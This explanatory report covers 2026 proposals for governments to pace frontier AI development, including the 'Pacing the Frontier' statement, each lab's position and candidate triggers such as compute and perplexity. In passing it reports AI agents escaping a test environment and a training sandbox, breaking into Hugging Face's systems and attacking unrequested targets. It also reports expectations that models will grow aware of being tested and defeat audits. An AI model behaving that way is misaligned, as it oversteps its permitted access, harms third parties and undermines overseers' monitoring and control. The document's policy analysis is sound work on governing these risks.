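# Conditional Government Pacing of AI Development: What the Labs' Endorsements Would Require and Why Labs Might Give Them

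## What conditional pacing means and where the idea came from

Conditional pacing is a proposed form of AI regulation in which a government, or several governments together, would limit how fast companies may make AI systems more capable. The limit would begin only once a stated condition was met, and a later review would end or change it. The proposal became prominent in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, a distinction that people on both sides of the argument have often missed.

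The companies are frontier developers, or labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its output on a vast body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second need about twelve days to perform 10^25 operations. Compute is an attractive basis for a limit because an inspector can in principle count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

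Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of designing, training and testing further AI systems. The degree of automation varies. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a model that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, the company wants a system that can set its own research questions. The intern still needs supervision. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to OpenAI figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

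Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each model helps build a more capable successor. In its full form, no human takes part. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described that form and said that the company had not reached it and that it was not inevitable.

The step from partial to full automation matters more than it may seem to because of Amdahl's law, which Favaro and Clark take from computing. Suppose machines take over a share *p* of the work of making a new model and do it *k* times faster than people did. The whole job then goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. With *p* at 90% and *k* at 100, the gain is about ninefold, because people still do the last tenth of the work at human speed. However large *k* becomes, the gain never passes tenfold. At *p* = 100% that limit disappears, and progress depends on how much compute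 the machines have and how efficiently they use it. The labs say they might want a way to slow development in that situation.

### Pacing, pausing, banning and testing

A pause stops a defined kind of work for a time, while a ban forbids it indefinitely or until someone meets a demanding test. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

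Pacing limits the speed of AI development without stopping it. The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can switch it off. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a signatory of the July statement, added that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Under such a rule, a lab could improve its models more quickly than it did in 2026.

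Ordinary release testing, by contrast, applies to finished models. An evaluator examines the model, and the developer holds it back or adds safeguards if the results are bad. This affects when customers get the model, but not necessarily how the lab uses it internally, where it may already be writing code for the next one. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suspects that new models will be private by default once automated research takes off. If he is right, release testing would miss most of the acceleration.

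A hypothetical law shows what the word "conditional" adds. It provides that if the best models' yearly gain on an agreed test ever doubles, no lab may use a newly trained model to build its successor until ninety days have passed, and that a panel must reconsider the rule after six months. The law restrains nobody until the doubling happens. Without the condition, the ninety-day waits would begin at once. Someone who thinks the present pace is perfectly safe can therefore support the law with the condition and oppose it without. The condition shifts the disagreement from whether AI is going too fast to what would count as too fast and who gets to decide.

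*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes tying a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities and notes that earlier calls for a moratorium had no such link. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The word "sufficiently" makes that statement easy to agree with, because each respondent could have a different threshold in mind.

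### From the pause letter to the labs

The best-known of those calls was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on March 22. The institute asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key actor, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter did not tie the pause to a future event, because the institute believed the time to pause had already come. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute explained that it was not seeking a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

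More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. The Decoder's selection of early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. It also found three researchers from Google's DeepMind, but the letter was mainly an appeal to the labs from people outside them.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) fairly describes how the campaign passed from skeptics, academics and opponents of data centers to the labs' co-founders and chief scientists. But it leaves out that OpenAI had written down a version of pacing before the pause letter appeared. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, the company said that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. The institute quoted the passage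 in its letter and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

Two months later, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new international organization behind the agreement. They thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and might fail even then. Their proposal was effectively a form of pacing, because it would slow development rather than stop it, but it had no trigger. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published in November, came closer to including one. It said that safety research could inform a decision on "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems neared recursive self-improvement.

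Anthropic's report of June 4, 2026 was the first detailed case from a lab that this point might be near. As of May, Claude, its AI model, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also had Claude-powered agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

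The models were weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed the model only the work up to that point, and had a second copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. The best model of April 2026 beat the human 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But the human was known to have erred in all of these cases, and in 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. All this is good evidence that research at Anthropic had sped up. It is much weaker evidence that the work would soon no longer need humans, and Favaro and Clark do not claim otherwise. They argue that the gains will keep compounding even if humans continue to set the direction.

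From this they concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A credible pause, they wrote, would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It would also need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Neither the 2023 letter nor Anthropic specified any of these.

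The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made controlling AI feel far more urgent, both inside and outside the labs.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after that disclosure, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Its signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that society may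 need "the option to buy time", but that competitive pressure discourages any one company or country from slowing alone, and the tools for slowing together do not exist.

The signatories' request is narrow. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They name no trigger, speed or date, and they leave open whether the tools should ever be used. Pacing would apply to the frontier of automated development and leave most uses of AI alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

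The statement drew 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A copy of the list saved that evening by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The entries include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Sutskever, who had put his name to OpenAI's speed-limit proposal three years before and by then led another company, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

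How much of each workforce does this represent? Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, made an early count, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026):

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

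These numbers are rough. Trask took the staff totals from LinkedIn, and they include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. The Google row probably overstates DeepMind's share of signatories, since it counts people from other parts of Google, such as Cloud, while the staff total seems to cover only DeepMind. A missing signature also doesn't imply opposition, especially on the first day. Still, the count shows that most lab employees had not signed. Support was highest among senior staff and at Anthropic.

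The people who signed the statement also disagreed with one another. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with the statement.

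### The dispute over the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, reviewed the text clause by clause. He was glad it existed and called it decent by the standards of 2024, but he thought it badly understated the danger. He argued that "not guaranteed" is a strange way to describe a good outcome when experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20% or above 90%, since nobody would keep a bridge open at such odds. He objected that the phrase "To realize AI's potential" treats the technology as a great good that needs a little care. "Emerging risks" could mean that summer's break-ins or the replacement of humanity, and he expected readers to think of the break-ins. He thought security measures would be futile once recursive self-improvement began in earnest,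 so listing them makes the problem look more ordinary than it is. He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, conceded much of this. He too found the opening sentence soft, and he preferred Soares's version of the central clause. But he argued that the wording suited a joint statement. The word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and the ambiguity about risk was deliberate because it let people with quite different views of the danger sign. He thought "pace" was a strong choice for the same reason, since a person could support getting ready to act without believing that the time to act had come.

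The signatories' comments support him on this point. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, and he objected to the phrase about AI's potential much as Soares did. He still signed, and so did Sawyer, who doubts that pacing would help at all. It is hard to imagine both men signing the kind of text Soares wanted. But this does not quite answer Soares's complaint that readers would get too mild an idea of what the people building AI believe, because an official can learn very little about how worried Thomas or Sawyer is from a statement both could sign.

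Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that the signatories had neither specified an intervention nor offered the kind of evidence that would persuade lawmakers. The vagueness also left others free to define "pacing" as they liked. The employees had asked Washington for tools that someone might use one day, but in September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), also called on the labs to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

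## What each company has endorsed and done

The July statement asked for tools but proposed no rule. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each described the kind of rules they wanted, and both had held back some of their own work. The heads of the other large AI companies mostly reacted to Anthropic and OpenAI, some warmly and some not.

The table covers only what the companies or the people who run them have said, because an employee's signature does not commit the employer. Dozens of Meta's employees signed the July statement, for example, but Meta's chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on their November 30 posts, and the others are based on public statements up to mid-September.

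| Company | Who would decide | What would trigger a limit | What would slow | Does it bind the company now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency, following a set procedure | A significantly more capable new model, or a capability threshold reached without matching safeguards | Use of new models to build better ones; training and release | Partly: it has adopted a shorter wait and other limits, which it can drop |
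| OpenAI | The labs, by agreement, with society deciding how far AI should go | Capability thresholds, with no numbers yet | Progress past each threshold | Not on speed, though it has agreed to admit outside evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps an industry-funded standards body | None named | None named | No |
| Microsoft | A broad group of companies, countries and academics | None named | AI development in general | No |
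| SpaceX (xAI) | Rival labs would review one another's models | Problems that the reviewers find | Releases | No |
| Meta | Each lab for itself | The lab's own view of what is safe | Its own training | No shared limit |
| Nvidia | Each company, guided by the market | The company's doubts about its product | Its own releases | No shared limit |

### Anthropic's three essays

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in three essays over six months, and he asked for more each time.

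The first, in June, was about releases. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, under which developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier AI could do to computer security. He wanted regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism.

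The proposal would make release testing legally binding. Amodei counted automated research among the dangers, but he described the government's power in terms of deployment, so it was unclear whether a lab could keep using a blocked model to build the next one. He also thought it was too early for anything tougher, but wrote that the time might come if the most powerful systems began to look less like airplanes and more like weaponizable nuclear materials.

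Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow the technology itself, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and he urged every lab to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

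Amodei also explained why he favored slowing down in 2026 but thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense. He had objected to the earlier pause because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so looking for those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have these abilities, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. He argued that the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and if labs spent that time on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Both conditions matter equally, because slowing down without doing that work would only postpone the danger.

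His plan had three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. That step does not itself slow development, because evaluators check whether a company keeps its promises, and Anthropic had not yet promised any particular limit on its speed.

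It made such a promise on November 30. That day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published what he called an early outline of possible legislation, built on five principles. Long passages of it appear in a commentary by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the outline would work as follows:

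- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, would keep a significantly more capable new model from helping to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
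- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go into training or use unless safety and security had improved to match.

The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This power was missing in June, and it would cover models that a lab keeps private.

The waiting period would begin whenever a lab finished a significantly more capable model, whether or not progress had sped up, so strictly speaking it is not conditional pacing. The proposal does include conditions, since an agency could lengthen the wait if it saw reason to, and the thresholds would hold back only a lab whose safeguards had fallen behind. Amodei had in effect moved from asking for an option to slow down later to asking for a modest slowdown now, which the agency could increase.

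Amodei still rejects a pause. He wrote in November that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland disagrees with most of this. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He notes that Amodei says little about international coordination in the new essay. He also doubts that a slowdown in the United States alone could last long enough, because the US lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety would take. But he supports the first three principles and agrees that the government should be able to block models,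 though he expects officials to face disputed judgment calls.

Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both points but objected to the premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks "very small", which he said Amodei asserts without argument. A wait of two or three months may be a sensible precaution if Amodei is right about that premise, but it may offer hardly any protection if he is wrong.

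### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI has written less about how a limit would work. Shortly after the company endorsed the July statement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI as models became more capable. He thought this was in everyone's interest, Axios reported. Only Altman has given this account, and he did not say that the officials had agreed to anything, which they may well not have. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter post about the two pacing essays, that when Amodei published his September essay, "Washington called it a hoax".

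In early September OpenAI came closer to describing a legal scheme. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would promote compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Stopping development goes beyond anything in the July statement. OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and Lehane wanted a federal framework to include common testing rules and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). Rules that trigger a slowdown would need measures like these, but Lehane did not say what result should trigger one.

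Altman then explained on X that under pacing, progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) take significant time and resources. He considered them well worth it. Constantin reported in *Sam Altman* (2026) that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. On this account, a lab slows by however long its safety work takes. Anthropic's waiting period, by contrast, would last a fixed time even if the lab finished its safety checks on the first day.

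On November 30, the same day as Amodei's third essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They proposed that there be "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, and that a lab have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each successive capability threshold. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

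OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. It thinks the first limit on AI's intelligence should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society should decide how far superintelligence eventually exceeds human intelligence. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it.

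Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, commented on *People must remain in control of the future*, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about the first principle. OpenAI would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, so no level of capability is permanently ruled out. The second principle is a stronger constraint, because a lab would have to stop at the threshold until it could demonstrate its safeguards. However, OpenAI has not said who would set the threshold or judge the evidence.

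The proposal also differs from the yearly speed limit that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in 2023. The 2026 version limits the level that AI may reach before its developers produce evidence of safety, so a lab with excellent safeguards could rush from one threshold to the next without breaking the second principle. That may be reasonable, but it does little to address the worry that society needs time to adjust even to AI that its developers can control. Altman has voiced that worry himself, saying on a podcast in the summer that the pace of development might have to allow "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities.

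Altman and Brockman addressed the other labs, and they also did not ask for a law. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. On its own, their argument describes an agreement within the industry, though read with the September post it is compatible with government control of the pace of AI. Of the two companies, only Anthropic has clearly asked for the government to have the power to stop a lab's internal training.

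### Where the other companies stand

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closest to endorsing Amodei's September plan. According to Huamani, he said that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves. It would develop tests in areas that matter to national security, and the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could afford good staff and enough computing power. Such a body could supply the measurements for a pacing scheme, but Hassabis presented it as a way to assess models and did not say that it should be able to slow anyone down.

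Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" for the sake of alignment and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he did not want a handful of companies to control the process, and asked for broad representation from countries, academia and the rest of the industry. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the goal of developing advanced AI safely but criticized Anthropic for treating Claude too much like a person, which he thinks makes the risks worse. Neither named a limit that Microsoft would accept.

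Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, reposted Amodei's essay with the comment "Dario is right". The repost may overstate their agreement. In an interview with The Economist that summer, Musk said that an official without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge whether a model should be released. He would rather give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since he thinks they would have an incentive to keep one another honest. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model, while Musk did not say who, if anyone, could stop a release if competitors found problems.

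Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safe training requires, and can do so on its own. He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. His claim that labs can act alone contradicts what the July signatories said about competitive pressure. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, was one of those signatories, and wrote in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Zuckerberg speaks for Meta, so Zhao's signature does not commit the company.

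Some OpenAI staff also go further than their employer. Leo Gao, who signed the July statement, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that the labs had to coordinate "to slow down the race" in order to survive. OpenAI's official posts support coordination but describe the danger much more mildly.

The firmest opposition came from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most of the labs use. He said that market forces were already at work and that no new laws or regulations were needed, because a company could pace itself until it was confident that it had a product the market would appreciate. At a San Francisco conference where Amodei also spoke, Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang and Zuckerberg would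 both leave the pace to each company. Zuckerberg relies on a lab's sense of responsibility and its legal liability, while Huang relies on customers, who can reject a bad product but have no say over a model that a lab keeps to itself.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done on their own

In his third essay, Amodei described several steps Anthropic had taken that no law required. The one closest to his proposed legislation is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh noted that Anthropic can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei presented the wait "as an experiment" and as a small first step, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

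Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic might lengthen the period over time, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the dangers of AI, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland expects the wait to delay automated research by weeks at most, but he thinks Anthropic will learn something from practicing the technique.

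The second step is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, so the model did not yet exist. The headlines *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) could mislead readers into thinking that a finished model would come out late. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Lifland thinks the delay matters less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept the wait up, because the company's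 other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, often by having its own models search for them. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security from the teams that make its models more capable. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior people in capability research. These transfers also slow capability work.

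Anthropic has separately paused the release of new frontier models to the general public, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Parekh wrote that the pause will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. Like release testing, this pause need not slow research inside the lab. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, a step more relevant to the pace of development.

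Anthropic can reverse all these steps. Parekh reported that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments, though Amodei also hopes to formalize them over time. Anthropic decides whether its security is good enough to begin pretraining in January, and has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied. Its embedded evaluators could report a broken promise but could not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing one openly. Amodei said the pretraining delay was not a response to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. That may be true of the delay, but the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's own lesser incidents were a large part of his reason for wanting to slow down.

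OpenAI paused training in response to security incidents. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training, and he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On August 18, four weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It stopped training and testing its most capable models altogether from September 20 to October 1, after another escape, this time by an agent that got out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

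OpenAI's pauses were shorter than Anthropic's six-week delay, but OpenAI may have given up at least as much. Its pauses interrupted work already under way, and the September one covered all of its most capable models, while Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one model. However, OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong and resumed within two weeks, whereas Anthropic chose to wait before anything had gone wrong with the model in question. In their November proposal, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and they used it to argue that all the labs should face the same limits.

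## Triggers: how to tell that progress is too fast

Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves when to slow their work in 2026, but a government scheme needs a trigger that outsiders can check. The six main candidates are the compute used to train a model, its perplexity, its score on an index of benchmarks, how far AI research has been automated, the capability thresholds in companies' safety policies, and serious incidents.

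These candidates become available at different times. A lab knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts, and it knows the model's perplexity when pretraining ends. Benchmark scores come later, and an incident may come only after the model has been in use for a while. The early measurements are also the least informative about what a model can do. Another weakness of most candidates is that they measure how capable AI is, not how fast it is improving, so measuring speed requires two readings taken some time apart.

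### Training compute

A compute trigger would take effect when a lab plans or finishes a training run above a set number of operations. The developer counts the operations, and an inspector could check the count against the number of chips and the hours they ran. This trigger could take effect earlier than any other, because a lab has to reserve the chips before the model exists.

But a given amount of compute yields more capability every year. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, developers each year need about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same level of capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and under 3 × 10^24 in two. After two years, a limit fixed at 10^26 would allow models that would have needed 36 times that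 much compute when lawmakers set it.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, some models that advanced the frontier were below 10^26, the line that California and New York use to decide which models count as frontier models.

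Kaplan expects the gap to widen. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because the threshold was based on compute alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. At Epoch's rate, this tenfold cut would offset about fifteen months of algorithmic progress.

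A lab could also stay below a limit on single training runs without cheating, by using more compute for experiments and for generating better training data, neither of which counts toward the final run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because these activities consume so much of it. A lab's total compute therefore remains worth watching, even though the size of one training run has become a poor guide to the resulting model's capabilities.

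### Perplexity

Perplexity measures the result of pretraining instead of the effort. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure its perplexity, a lab takes text that the model has not seen and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*),

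which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. In powers of two, the negative logarithms are 1, 2, 1 and 3. They add up to 7 and average 7/4, so the perplexity is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. (Any base gives the same answer if the logarithm and the exponential share it.) The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the average itself, before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

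OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for shared limits on November 22, 2026, eight days before Altman and Brockman took it up in a post. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of modern AI engineering consists of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. He believes that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from progress on compression. If so, perplexity could give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. It is a single number that does not saturate, as a benchmark does when models answer every question, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also works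 the same way whether people or machines did the research.

Pachocki backed the proposal with data that labs normally keep secret. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, measured on part of the company's own code, had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. In the same range, he expects models to become more aware of being tested and current audits of their behavior to work less well. He wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit before reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He did not say where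 the first limit should be or when it should apply (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

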